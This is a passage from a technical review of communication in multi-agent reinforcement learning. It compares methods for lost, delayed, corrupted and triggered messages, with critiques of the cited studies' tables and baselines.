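| Full sharing in training, zeros for gaps | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Message dropout | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| MARO | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| MARO, trained with gaps | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Full sharing | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

With QMIX, training with gaps raised MARO's score from 0.44 to 0.60, which is better than the silent team and closes 38% of the gap. With MAPPO, it lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.09, and message dropout failed almost completely. The researchers recommend treating training with gaps as a setting to tune for each task, because neither version of MARO was better everywhere.

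With IQL, the team trained with message dropout also scored higher than the team with full sharing, 0.53 against 0.48. As in the grid experiment by Liu and colleagues, the full-sharing team must have learned a poor policy. When a method closes more than 100% of the gap, the full-sharing score is usually too low.

An earlier paper, *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), reports a similar result in a simpler task, in which a speaker directs a listener to a target. When the researchers dropped 25% of the messages, the agents learned about as well as they did without the losses. The researchers suggest that a listener that hears nothing can observe its own velocity and keep moving the same way, which is usually right. Agents trained with lost messages were also much more robust when tested at other loss rates.

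The learners in that study reused old experience, and the researchers recalculated the old messages to match what the speaker would now send. When they did this without also dropping a quarter of the recalculated messages, most of the benefit disappeared. The training data then represented a more reliable link than the one the agents had.

### What the curves over p measure

Santos and colleagues also tested the trained teams at fixed values of p. In the combinations highlighted in their main comparison, MARO's return rose with p and was at least as good as the silent team's even at p = 0. The dropout methods sometimes did worse than the silent team at low p, for example in SpreadXY-4 with MAPPO. MARO trained without gaps did badly at low p in foraging with QMIX and in HearSee with MAPPO, and training with gaps largely fixed this.

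Every MARO episode begins with full sharing, so a team at p = 0 receives one snapshot, whereas a silent team receives none. Setting p = 0 is therefore equivalent to periodic sharing with a period longer than the episode, not to silence. The initial snapshot can help a great deal. In HearSee, the landmark doesn't move, so the agent that couldn't see it knows its position for the rest of the episode. The other agent learns its own position and can try to keep track of it from there.

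The curves also describe one team that has to act at every p without knowing its value, so they don't give the best return a team could reach at each p. In an earlier version of the paper, Santos and colleagues point out that any fixed communication matrix turns the problem into an ordinary Dec-POMDP, so a designer who knows the link quality could train a team for it. Such a team might do better at p = 0.1 than one trained across all values. Someone choosing a sharing period would need results from teams trained separately for each value, which this study doesn't report.

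### Random gaps and regular gaps

A link that works with probability 1/k at each step delivers a snapshot every k steps on average, the same rate as a fixed schedule with period k, but the team sometimes waits much longer than k steps. The chance that the link delivers nothing for m steps in a row is (1 − 1/k)ᵐ. With k = 10, this is 35% for 10 steps and 12% for 20.

Long gaps contain more steps than short ones, so a step picked at random is more likely to fall in a long gap. The average age of information is therefore k − 1 steps with random arrival, twice the (k − 1)/2 steps with regular arrival. The table applies this to the flipping-state example, where the state changes with probability 0.1 per step, and assumes that each snapshot reaches all agents at the same time.

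| Average interval k | Average age, regular | Average age, random | Chance that a random gap exceeds 2k steps | Share of the gap closed, regular | Share of the gap closed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 6% | 90% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 11% | 67% | 56% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 9 | 12% | 45% | 36% |
| 20 | 9.5 | 19 | 13% | 25% | 21% |

Regular snapshots are better here because the small extra benefit of a snapshot that comes soon after another doesn't make up for the long waits elsewhere. The advantage is modest, at most 11 percentage points in the table. Long gaps could reduce performance much more in a task where the team has to act together at unpredictable moments and mistakes are heavily penalised.

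Links that work at random and independently also create very little common information. Suppose two agents each receive the other's observation with probability 0.25, independently. Both receive one at the same step only 6% of the time, and exactly one agent does 38% of the time. A snapshot every fourth step reaches both agents 25% of the time and never reaches just one. With three agents there are six directed links, and all six work at once in one step out of 4,096 on average. Random links do give at least one agent new information more often, 44% of the time in the two-agent case, which may be better in tasks where one informed agent can act alone.

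Santos and colleagues partly tested this. In one series, they drew a separate p for each direction of each link and kept it for the whole episode, and in another they drew new values every five steps. On average, half of the observations arrive in both series, but long outages are much more common in the first. The chance of receiving nothing on a link for 20 steps is about 5% if p stays the same and less than 0.1% if it changes every five steps. The table gives the returns in HearSee with MAPPO, where the silent team scored −70.5 and the full-sharing team −25.7.

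| Method | Same p all episode | New p every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing in training, zeros for gaps | −79.1 | −53.3 |
| Dropout with flags | −30.4 | −26.8 |
| MARO | −33.4 | −27.5 |

With the same average amount of information, every method did better when long outages were rare. The team that replaces missing information with zeros went from doing worse than not communicating to closing 38% of the performance gap, while MARO went from 83% to 96%. The pattern of outages therefore matters most to agents that have no way to compensate for missing information. Information did not arrive at regular intervals in either series, and the results could differ in a slower task.

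Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, tested longer gaps. They trained teams on StarCraft maps with perfect communication, then dropped 90% of the messages, so that runs of losses averaged 10 steps. They gave each agent a module called Herald, which keeps a running summary of what the agent has received, uses it to predict missing messages, and assigns each prediction a confidence score. The agent gives less weight to low-scoring predictions.

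Across five maps, teams with Herald won 92% as often as with perfect communication. Hu and colleagues also retested MARO's predictor. On the corridor map, it raised the win rate to 41.6%, compared with 13.5% for a team that left out missing messages. On two other maps it did worse than leaving them out, and on one of those its win rate was 0.8%, compared with 8.8%. Hu and colleagues trained the predictor on top of finished agents, whereas Santos and colleagues trained predictor and agents together, so they tested MARO's core idea but not quite the original method.

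They then clustered the losses while keeping the loss rate the same, which lengthened the average gap by a factor of 1.43. Versions of Herald trained on independent losses still worked on corridor. A predictor that has learned how the team behaves doesn't seem to need to train on the exact pattern of gaps, at least within this range.

The comparison with no messages is less useful in this study, because the team that scored 6.1% on corridor without messages had trained with them. Santos and colleagues' foraging results show that such a team can do much worse than one trained without messages from the start. It is therefore unknown how much of the true value of communication remains on these maps when 90% of messages are lost.

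### Truly periodic sharing

*Periodic Communication for Distributed Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Partially Observable Environment* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is an early study in which each agent compresses its observation and sends it to the others at fixed intervals. Between exchanges, agents have only their own observations, so the researchers compared several ways of predicting teammates' compressed observations in simulation. This is close to what MARO does, but with a schedule instead of a random link. The simulations also examined the effect of partial views. The paper is three pages long, so it is better evidence that the problem is old than of how large the effects are.

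Few later experiments vary a fixed period while holding everything else constant. Researchers have mostly studied random losses, delays, and agents that decide when to communicate. A direct test would train a separate team for each period, along with a silent team and a full-sharing one. It would also compare each schedule with a random link that has the same average rate. Until someone runs this test on several tasks, estimates of how much a given period helps have to come from small solved problems and experiments on random links.

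Work on sharing during training gives some support for limiting the gaps between exchanges. In *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026), agents learn from data exchanged in an earlier round, reweighted to suit their current policies. All agents start a new exchange when a measure of change passes a threshold or when too many rounds have gone by. The limit on rounds is needed because the old policies become a poor basis for reweighting and the agents can drift apart. It caps the age of information, as a fixed period does, but the agents exchange what they need for learning, not observations to act on.

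### Messages that arrive late

A snapshot can also be out of date when it arrives. If the team sends one every k steps and it takes d steps to arrive, it is between d and d + k − 1 steps old when the agents use it. In the flipping-state example with a period of 10 steps, a three-step delay cuts the share of the gap closed from 45% to 23%.

Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, separate two effects of a late message. The gain is how much better the receiver does with the late message than with none. The delay cost is how much worse the receiver does with it than with the same sender's current information. A three-step-old snapshot of the flipping state is right 76% of the time, which is 26 percentage points better than a guess and 24 points worse than a fresh snapshot, so it is still well worth using.

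In their method, a neural network trained with access to global information estimates the gain as a difference in expected return. For the cost they use a proxy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the receiver's action probabilities with the current message and with the late one. This measures how different two probability distributions are and is zero if they are the same. The score for a message is then

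score = gain − λ × cost,

where λ sets the weight of the cost. An agent requests a message from a teammate only if it predicts a positive score.

Gao and colleagues justify the proxy with a bound on the return a receiver loses through delay:

loss ≤ (2R / (1 − γ)) × E[ Σ γᵗ √(Dₜ / 2) ],

where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value, γ the discount factor and Dₜ the divergence at step t. The bound confirms that a late message costs nothing if it never changes what the receiver does. As an estimate of the loss it is very loose. No two policies can differ in return by more than 2R/(1 − γ), and if the divergence is the same at every step, the bound is lower than this only when D is below 2(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 this is 0.0002, roughly the difference between choosing an action 50% of the time and 51% of the time. The proxy also counts a switch between two equally good actions as a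 cost.

The method, CDCMA, has two other parts. The sender predicts its own observations a few steps ahead and includes them in the message, so the message is still useful on arrival. The receiver combines late messages by weighing both their content and the score each message had when the receiver requested it. The researchers tested CDCMA with random delays of one to five steps, which the agents could not observe, and with four training runs per setting. The table compares it with two other methods at the easiest and hardest of four delay distributions. The first two tasks are scored by reward and the StarCraft maps by win rate.

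| Task | CDCMA, easiest | CDCMA, hardest | TGCNet, easiest | TGCNet, hardest | CoDe, easiest | CoDe, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation | −1.70 | −1.89 | −2.08 | −2.56 | −3.11 | −4.42 |
| Predator Prey | −0.93 | −0.97 | −1.53 | −1.75 | −1.82 | −1.85 |
| StarCraft, 1o_2r_vs_4r | 87.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 49.2% | 58.6% | 24.2% |
| StarCraft, 1o_10b_vs_1r | 92.2% | 73.4% | 66.4% | 44.5% | 32.8% | 25.0% |

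CDCMA did best throughout, but its win rate on the StarCraft maps still fell by 19 to 24 points as the delays got harder. In Cooperative Navigation, removing the sender's predictions did more harm than removing any other part. In Predator Prey, where the longest delay is five steps, predicting up to five steps ahead helped, but predicting ten steps ahead was worse than five because the errors accumulated. In Cooperative Navigation, a team trained on the easiest delays scored −1.93 on the hardest delays, almost as good as the −1.89 of a team trained on the hardest delays.

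The main comparison doesn't include a team trained without messages, so it can't show whether late messages are better than none for the weaker methods, one of which won no games on the second StarCraft map. It's also odd that CoDe, which was designed for delays, did worse than TGCNet, which assumes messages arrive instantly. Gao and colleagues had to reimplement CoDe, and they ran DACOM, another method for delays, without the component that handles waiting. The table is therefore better evidence about how CDCMA performs at different delays than about how the methods rank.

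They also assume that every message eventually arrives, that delays never exceed a known limit and that requests are instant. If a link both lost and delayed messages, agents would also need prediction like MARO's.

### Messages that are wrong

When messages are lost or delayed, agents may have to rely on old information, but that information was true when it was sent. Compression introduces errors, though not deliberate ones. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* describes agents that save bandwidth by converting each message into a sum of waves of different frequencies and sending only part of the result, from which the receiver reconstructs an approximate message. The paper reports that the agents still performed well under heavy compression. This kind of error affects all messages in the same way, so agents can learn to adapt to it. False messages from an attacker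 are harder to handle because the attacker can choose the error that does the most damage.

Hu and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on corridor, with 90% of genuine messages still missing. Each message has 33 fields, 32 for the sender's summary of its situation and one for its action. In the first attack, they changed between 10 and 30 fields at random. In the second, they replayed a genuine message from 10 to 30 steps earlier as if it were new. In the third, they changed the fields that would most disturb the receiver's decision, which requires the attacker to know the receiver's internal state.

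The third attack did the most damage, even with 10 fields changed and false messages in only 10% of steps. Replays did the least, which fits the general pattern that stale messages do less harm than false ones, since an old message still contains information. The first attack sometimes raised the win rate above the 52.5% that Herald reached without an attack. False messages always arrived in this test while most genuine ones didn't, so a message with 10 wrong fields also brought 23 correct ones. The experiment therefore measures the harm of corruption minus the benefit of extra messages, and it probably understates the harm on a link that otherwise works well.

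Herald's defence is a local check that each receiver carries out before using a message:

1. The receiver predicts what the message should contain, using its own history and its own current situation.
2. It measures how far the actual message is from the prediction, and also how uncertain the prediction was. A surprising message is more suspicious if the receiver had good reason to expect something else.
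3. A classifier turns these measures into a trust score between 0 and 1.
4. The receiver adjusts the score by comparing the message with those from other teammates, giving less weight to teammates it trusts less.
5. If the score is below a threshold, it discards the message and predicts the content as if the message had been lost.

The check restored much of the lost performance, including at attack rates higher than in training and when the attacker had taken over whole agents. But the researchers trained a separate checker for each kind of attack and tested it only on that kind, so it is unclear how well a checker would handle other kinds.

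*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) uses a simpler check. A classifier reads the receiver's observation, its memory and the message, and produces a weight for the message. In the training data, the researchers label a message reliable if it points the receiver towards its best action. The labels therefore reflect usefulness rather than truth. In the two-sensor game, an honest but wrong reading would count as unreliable, and a lie that happened to help would count as reliable.

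### When the whole team holds the same wrong snapshot

A corrupted snapshot misleads every agent at once, whereas a corrupted message on one link misleads only one. Each agent also acts on the snapshot confidently because it knows the others have it too. Whether this is worse depends on how many agents must be correct for the task to succeed. Suppose three agents must each name the state, and any copy of the information is wrong with probability 0.1.

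| What the team needs | Each agent has its own copy, with independent errors | All agents have the same copy |
|---|---|---|
| All three correct | 73% | 90% |
| At least two correct | 97% | 90% |

When all agents must agree, a shared error does less harm than independent errors, which break the agreement more often. A shared error does more harm when a majority is enough, because independent errors then mostly cancel out. Periodic sharing also makes errors last longer, since with a period of 10 a wrong snapshot stays in use for up to 10 steps, whereas a team that shares at every step would replace it at the next one.

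Having each agent compare the snapshot with what it sees may not help, because agents who follow their own readings instead of a shared snapshot often disagree, as in the flipping-state example. If the snapshot is right 90% of the time and two agents must both name the correct state, their sensors would have to be right about 95% of the time to do as well as the snapshot. With 70% sensors, an agent should still believe the snapshot after one contrary reading, since the snapshot is still right with probability 79%. Three contrary readings in a row bring that probability below half.

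Dec-Tiger is harsher. The agents do worse when only one of them doubts the snapshot, whether or not it is right. If the snapshot points to the wrong door, they lose 50 when both open that door and 101 when one opens it while the other listens. If it points to the right door, they gain 20 when both open it but only 9 when one listens. If both listen, they lose only 2.

A check is therefore safest when all agents reach the same verdict. They can if they use only common information, for instance by comparing a new snapshot with the previous one and rejecting it if the change is impossible in k steps. Every agent has both snapshots, so they all accept or all reject the new one. However, this catches only implausible errors, and a replayed snapshot from a few steps ago would usually pass. Checks like Herald's use private evidence and can catch more, but under heavy loss each receiver has a different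 history and may reach a different verdict. Hu and colleagues report win rates, which don't measure how often their receivers agreed about what to reject.

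## Experiments that choose the moment to share

A fixed schedule delivers a snapshot even if nothing has changed since the last one. Triggered sharing can avoid these unnecessary messages. In the flipping-state example, suppose one agent always sees the state and tells the others only when it changes. The state flips with probability 0.1 per step, so the agent sends about 10 messages in 100 steps. The others always know the state, because silence means that nothing has changed, and the team closes the whole gap. A snapshot every 10 steps takes about as many messages but closes only 45% of the gap.

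This example is unusually favourable to triggered sharing because one agent sees everything that matters, knows what the others last heard, and can rely on its messages arriving. In most tasks, an agent has to judge how useful its information would be to teammates without knowing what they already know.

### Learned gates and event triggers

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, introduced IC3Net, in which each agent learns when to open a gate. Agent j has a recurrent network whose hidden state hⱼ summarises its history. A small network turns hⱼ into a gate value gⱼ, which is 1 if the agent will share its hidden state at the next step and 0 if not. Each agent receives the average over its teammates,

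cⱼ = C × (1 / (J − 1)) × Σ gₖhₖ,

where the sum runs over the other agents k, J is the number of agents and C is a learned matrix. The gate learns through REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes choices more likely if high rewards followed them.

The main test was Predator-Prey, in which agents that see only one cell around them hunt a stationary prey. In the version below, each agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey and gains 0.05 per step afterwards, whatever its teammates do. The table gives the average number of steps to finish an episode.

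| Method | 5 agents, 10 × 10 grid | 10 agents, 20 × 20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| No communication, individual rewards | 28.1 | 75.0 |
| Constant communication, averaged rewards (CommNet) | 13.1 | 76.5 |
| Learned gate, individual rewards (IC3Net) | 13.0 | 52.4 |
| Constant communication, individual rewards | not reported | 50.2 |

In the first three rows, a learned gate succeeds on the large grid where constant communication fails, but the difference comes from the rewards rather than the gate. CommNet trains every agent on the team's average reward, which gives an agent little information about its own contribution. The last row, from the appendix, shows that constant communication did as well as the gate once agents had individual rewards. In a fully cooperative version of the hunt, the gates stayed open almost all the time, since sending messages carried no penalty. IC3Net therefore shows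 that agents can learn to withhold information from competitors, but it gives little evidence about saving messages within a team.

*Event-Triggered Communication Network with Limited-Bandwidth Constraint for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduces ETCNet, which limits the number of messages directly. It borrows from event-triggered control, in which a device sends an update only when its situation has changed enough since the last one. A gate controls when an agent sends by comparing its current message with the last one it sent, and receivers keep using the last message until a new one arrives. The researchers first trained the agents with full communication. They then froze the agents and trained only the gate, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each message sent and adjusting the penalty until the team kept within its bandwidth limit.

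In the navigation task used to test ETCNet, each of two agents knows only the other's destination, and the destinations sometimes move. ETCNet needed 16.50 steps while sending on 46% of steps, compared with 16.20 steps for full communication. With tighter limits on communication, it sent on 24% and 14% of steps and still performed close to full communication. When the researchers replaced missing messages with zeros instead of the last message, the agents went back towards communicating at every step. In one episode, an agent saw its partner's destination move and sent nothing, because the old message still led the partner in the right direction. The gate had learned to respond to changes that affect the partner's next action, which are fewer than the changes in what the agent sees.

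### Does the timing matter, or only the number of messages?

Agents that perform well with few messages may not have chosen good moments to send them, since the same number of messages at arbitrary moments might have worked as well. Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on the same navigation task by comparing their method, ECNet, with gates that open at random. ECNet also penalises agents for each message, but it trains the gate and the messages together.

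| When agents send | Share of steps with a message | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 14.80 |
| Learned gate, small penalty | 29% | 16.35 |
| Learned gate, larger penalty | 16% | 17.85 |
| At random | 50% | 18.65 |
| At random | 30% | 22.17 |
| At random | 15% | 29.40 |

When agents communicate at about 30% of steps, learned timing takes 1.6 more steps than constant communication, while random timing takes 7.4 more. At about 15%, the differences are 3.1 and 14.6 steps. Timing therefore matters more when messages are scarce. Random timing is a weak baseline, though. In the flipping-state example, regular snapshots closed up to 11 percentage points more of the gap than random ones at the same rate, and the table doesn't include a regular schedule.

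Vijay and colleagues also argue that ETCNet's training achieved little, because a random gate at 50% nearly matches it. That comparison uses scores from two different studies. Relative to the full-communication team in the same study, ETCNet lost only 0.3 steps, while the random gate lost 3.9.

In a hunt with 10 agents on a 20 × 20 grid, the same researchers counted an episode as a success if all agents stood on the prey's cell together within 80 steps. Agents without communication succeeded in 14% of episodes, and agents with constant communication in 66% to 81%, depending on the network. The best learned gate reached 83% with about a quarter of the messages. Results varied widely, and with one type of network, a team trained with a higher penalty for messages succeeded more often than one trained with a lower penalty (59% against 50%). Chance in training therefore probably affects how such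 methods rank.

Early in training, messages are meaningless and reduce reward, so agents that learn a gate tend to close it before they have learned to send useful ones. Vijay and colleagues avoided this by removing the penalty in half of the training episodes and telling the agents which kind of episode they were in.

### Sharing when beliefs differ

A gate that learns only from reward gives no reason for opening at a particular moment. In *When to Communicate*, Teoman Kaman replaces IC3Net's gate with an explicit rule, which opens the channel when two agents' beliefs differ by enough:

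1. Each agent passes its hidden state through one extra layer, which outputs eight probabilities that sum to 1. Kaman treats these as the agent's belief about a hidden state of the world with eight possible values.
2. The rule measures how far agent i's belief bᵢ is from agent j's belief bⱼ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(bᵢ ‖ bⱼ) = Σ bᵢ(k) ln(bᵢ(k) / bⱼ(k)), summed over the eight values k.
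3. Agent i communicates with agent j at step t if the divergence between their beliefs at step t − 1 was greater than a threshold ε.

Kaman tested the rule on IC3Net's predator-prey task with individual rewards. Episodes lasted at most 40 steps on the small grid and 80 on the large one, and the gated methods used five random seeds.

| Method | Small grid, steps | Small grid, success | Large grid, steps | Large grid, success |
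|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 39.98 | 0% | 80.00 | 0% |
| Constant communication | 37.19 | 18% | 80.00 | 0% |
| Learned gate (IC3Net) | 27.22 | 88.6% | 75.31 | 31% |
| Belief rule, ε = 0.1 | 27.67 | 86.4% | 75.49 | 28% |
| Belief rule, ε = 0.3 | 27.26 | 84.7% | 74.21 | 35% |
| Belief rule, ε = 0.5 | 28.13 | 87.4% | 73.84 | 42% |
| Belief rule, ε = 1.0 | 28.73 | 86.9% | 75.60 | 35% |

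On the small grid, the learned gate did slightly better than the belief rule at every threshold. On the large grid, the best threshold raised success from 31% to 42%. The gain in steps was only 1.47, while the standard deviation between seeds was 1.82 for the learned gate and 1.20 for the belief rule. The gain in success is clearer, at about two and a half standard errors, but Kaman chose the threshold of 0.5 as the best of four on the same runs, which makes it look better than it would in a new test. The learned gate used fewer messages than the belief rule throughout training.

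The top two rows can't support Kaman's conclusion that selective communication is necessary. Each small-grid figure comes from a single seed. Constant communication scored 0% on the large grid, but about 80% in Vijay and colleagues' experiments on a similar hunt. The constantly communicating team also learns from averaged rewards and the gated teams from individual ones, as in the original IC3Net comparison, so the gate isn't the only difference between them.

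The learned gate performed much worse in Kaman's study than in the original by Singh and colleagues. On the large grid, Kaman's gated agents needed about 75 steps, compared with 52.4 in the original. Singh and colleagues reported about 75 for agents that never communicate. On the small grid, Kaman's gated agents needed 27.22 steps, close to the original 28.1 for silent agents. Kaman attributes the shortfall to tuning that the original paper didn't report, but the two studies may also count steps differently. Either way, Kaman compares two gates in a setting where communication doesn't seem to help much with either.

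### What the belief rule needs to know

To apply the rule, agent i needs agent j's belief. Kaman uses the beliefs from the previous step so that the decision doesn't depend on a message that hasn't arrived yet, but agent i doesn't know agent j's previous belief either unless agent j has sent it. In a simulator, one program holds all the beliefs and can compare them. Separate robots would have to send their beliefs at every step, so the team would never be silent. These messages would be fairly small, since a belief has eight numbers and a full message has 128.

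In the two-sensor game, comparing the agents' beliefs is enough to reveal whether their readings match. If the readings match, the beliefs are identical and the divergence is 0. If they conflict, one agent puts 70% on 1 and the other 30%, and the divergence is 0.34. With a threshold of 0.3, the gate therefore opens only when the readings conflict. An agent that knows whether the gate is open can name its own reading when it is closed and the agreed value when it is open. The pair then scores 0.70, the same as if they had pooled their readings, without sending a message through the gate.

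The divergence also depends on the direction in which it is measured. Suppose one agent is 90% sure of the state and the other has no idea. The divergence is 0.37 from the informed agent's belief to the uninformed agent's, and 0.51 in the opposite direction. At Kaman's best threshold of 0.5, only the uninformed agent sends a message, even though it has nothing to report.

Kaman's account of the first step contradicts the rule. All agents begin with a uniform belief, so every divergence is 0, and the rule as written keeps every gate closed. The text says the opposite, that everyone communicates at the first step *because* the divergence is 0 and that the gate starts to block messages as beliefs move apart. The discrepancy matters at the start of a hunt, because the agents have just appeared in different places and each has something new to report.

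In a second experiment, on Simple Spread, the gate stayed open all the time at every threshold from 0.5 to 10, so all these runs used effectively the same communication. Yet their average rewards varied from −237.5 to −218.3, a 19-point range that is larger than the 12-point improvement Kaman credits to the extra layer. To exceed a threshold of 10, one agent must give some value at least 22,000 times the probability that another gives it, which is strange for agents that all see the same landmarks and teammates. The eight numbers probably don't represent beliefs about the world in the usual sense. In Kaman's equations they affect only the gate, and the gate sends no error signal back to the layer, so it is unclear how training could give them a meaning.

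### Merging beliefs too early

Even when agents can communicate freely, acting on what they learn may hurt if it makes them all do the same thing. *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication* (Abdelnaby and Leahy, 2026) studies this in a task where two or three agents search for a target on a grid of up to 100 × 100 cells. An agent's sensor detects the target 80% of the time when the agent is on the target's cell and gives a false alarm 10% of the time elsewhere. Each agent keeps a probability map of the target's location. Contacts happen at random times, on average every 5 to 200 steps, and connect all agents at once.

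Agents usually merge their maps at every contact. Abdelnaby and Leahy argue that this wastes effort early in the search, because agents with the same map rank the cells in the same order and go to the same places. Suppose the merged map gives one cell a 0.4 probability of containing the target and another 0.3. Each agent has a 0.8 chance of detecting a target in the cell it checks. If two agents both check the first cell, the chance that at least one detects the target is 0.4 × 0.96, or 38%. If they check one cell each, the chance is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

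The merging rule uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability map is. At each contact, the agents exchange and average their entropies, then divide the average by the maximum possible entropy, that of a map that rates all cells equally. They merge their maps only if the result is below 0.6. Until then, each agent keeps its own map and searches independently.

The gate alone had little effect. Over 12,960 trials per method, map quality, the average probability that agents gave to the target's true cell, was 0.225 with the gate and 0.218 for the same merging method without it. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.058). Changing how agents plan after merging raised map quality much more, to 0.300. With this change, agents that have merged stop trying to reduce uncertainty and head for likely cells, with a penalty for choosing the same one.

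On a smaller set of tests, the researchers also ran a team that pools every observation at every step:

| Method | Map quality | Target found | Steps when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge at every contact | 0.396 | 91.1% | 421 |
| Merge only when entropy is low | 0.412 | 92.6% | 434 |
| Pool every observation at every step | 0.552 | 95.4% | 323 |
| Merge when entropy is low, then change planner | 0.593 | 93.8% | 296 |

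Abdelnaby and Leahy stress that their full method produced better maps than full pooling, but full pooling found the target more often. They didn't test full pooling with the new planner that their full method uses, so their table isn't evidence that communicating less helps. A pooling team has a common map from the first step, so it should have suffered most if early agreement were the main problem. Instead, it did much better than the gate without the new planner.

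Part of the harm probably comes from the agents averaging their maps, which is different from pooling the observations behind them. If one agent has searched a cell thoroughly and rates it at 0.05, while its teammate has never been there and rates it at 0.25, the average is 0.15, which brings back a possibility that the first agent had nearly ruled out. The researchers give more weight to the agent that has visited the cell more often, which reduces this error but can't remove it. Agents that share a map can also avoid duplicating work by agreeing in advance who takes the most likely cell and who takes the next, as the imaginary coordinator would.

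There is better evidence that early consensus does harm when agents share during training. *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, 2022) trained groups of 10 agents to combine elements into new ones. Each agent worked in its own copy of the environment and could copy past experiences to its neighbours. In one task, two paths each led to a decent result, but the best result required combining them. Fully connected groups never found it, because agents who learn from the same experiences all settle on the first good solution. Groups of pairs whose members sometimes visited other pairs found it in 65% of trials. On a task with a single path, connectivity made no significant difference to success. *Improved Learning in Evolution Strategies via Sparser Inter-Agent Network Topologies* (2017) likewise found that learners with few links learned faster and reached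 higher rewards than nearly fully connected ones.

The agents in these studies did not have to act together, and Nisioti and colleagues switched off sharing during testing, so the results concern how widely a group explores. In the search task, by contrast, agents lose coverage while acting, and a better plan can restore it without reducing communication.

### Synchronising when estimates have drifted

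Xiong and Singh, in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints*, apply a trigger to sharing during training, where agents learn from reweighted old data between exchanges. For each of an agent's actions, the rule tracks the estimated reward of that action given what its teammates now do. If t is the number of updates since the last exchange, the agents start a new one when either of these holds:

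- some action's estimated reward has moved by more than a limit proportional to 1/t;
- t has reached a maximum, which grows slowly as the target error ε gets smaller.

The first limit tightens with time, so a change that the agents tolerate soon after one exchange triggers another exchange later. The agents also use the gradient from the last exchange to predict their next policies and collect data for those policies in advance, which keeps the old data useful for longer. Xiong and Singh proved that the number of exchanges needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to ε^(−3/4), while the number of updates grows in proportion to 1/ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.0001 takes about 10,000 updates but 1,000 exchanges.

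In the single-step games covered by the proof, agents can check the rule without sending messages. Each exchange gives all agents the same data and policies, so each can work out how every policy changes afterwards and reach the same conclusion. In tasks with many steps, the rule depends on how often the team has visited each state, which agents can learn only by communicating. They therefore check only 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds after the last policy update. In a thousand rounds without an update, this takes 10 checks, but the agents may take up to twice as long to notice a change as they would by checking every round.

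The training experiments all share data at fixed intervals, so they don't test the trigger. In a game with three agents, a team that exchanged data every 500 episodes, 10 times in total, did as well as one that exchanged data after every episode, 5,000 times in total. On standard benchmarks, a modified version of MAPPO that exchanged data a tenth as often learned more slowly but reached similar final results, while ordinary MAPPO failed at the same interval. In the StarCraft tasks, the researchers lengthened the interval only after the team was winning 30% of its games, because learning from old data works badly at the start. These learners therefore needed frequent sharing early on, whereas the search agents postponed merging until late.

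### Predictability

With a fixed period, agents know when the next message is due, so the network can reserve capacity and a robot can delay a risky move until the next snapshot. Most triggers give no such notice. Baumann and Schön (2023), in *On the trade-off between event-based and periodic state estimation under bandwidth constraints*, point out that a trigger that fires at the last moment leaves no time to reassign radio slots, and that in the worst case all agents send at once. The network must then have room for all of them, so the trigger doesn't reduce the capacity it needs.

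One remedy is for agents to announce how urgently they need a slot, but the announcements also use bandwidth. In one simulation, which involved no learning, 20 systems reported to a central estimator that tracked their states. When the systems took turns, five could report at each step, so each reported every four steps. With announcements, only two could report at each step. The two schemes did about equally well when the systems were alike. When one system became harder to predict, the announcement scheme did better because it gave that system more slots. When most of the systems changed at once, taking turns did better because the total number of slots mattered more than which systems got them.

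Another remedy is to set the time of the next exchange during the current one, as Goldman and Zilberstein's robots did by looking it up from their distance apart. This makes a trigger as predictable as a schedule, but it can't react to anything that happens between exchanges. In simulations in *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016), such rules were the least accurate for a given amount of communication, immediate triggers were the most accurate, and rules that decided a few steps ahead were in between.

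Researchers also often compare triggers with sending at every step, which is a weak baseline. *Event-triggered second-moment stabilization of linear systems under packet drops* (2016) proves that its trigger sends fewer messages than this baseline, but notes that sending at a longer fixed interval might achieve the same goal.

### Silence that means something

Triggered sharing saves messages because the receiver learns something even when no message arrives. *Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2017) shows that the timing of a triggered message reveals something about the state beyond the message's content. It also shows that delays reduce this benefit and, at a critical delay, cancel it out.

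Lost messages do more damage, because a receiver can't distinguish a lost message from the absence of news. If one in ten messages from the agent that reports only changes of the flipping state reaches no one, the others name the wrong value after each loss until the next flip, 10 steps later on average. The team is then wrong on 9% of steps and closes 82% of the gap. A snapshot every 10 steps with the same losses closes only 41%. But if the link breaks completely, agents on a schedule notice at the next missing snapshot, while agents that rely on change reports go on assuming that nothing has changed.

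Limiting how long the sender can stay silent reduces the damage. The scheduler in *Average Communication Rate for Event-Triggered Stochastic Control Systems* (2023) and Xiong and Singh's rule both set such a limit. In the flipping-state example, if the sender repeats the state after 20 silent steps, it sends only about 11.4 messages per 100 steps instead of 10, and the receiver can notice a broken link within 20 steps.

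### The cost of deciding

A fixed schedule needs only a clock. A trigger needs information, and sometimes that information belongs to someone else:

| Rule | Information it needs | Messages needed to decide | Do all agents know the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | The time | None | Yes, in advance |
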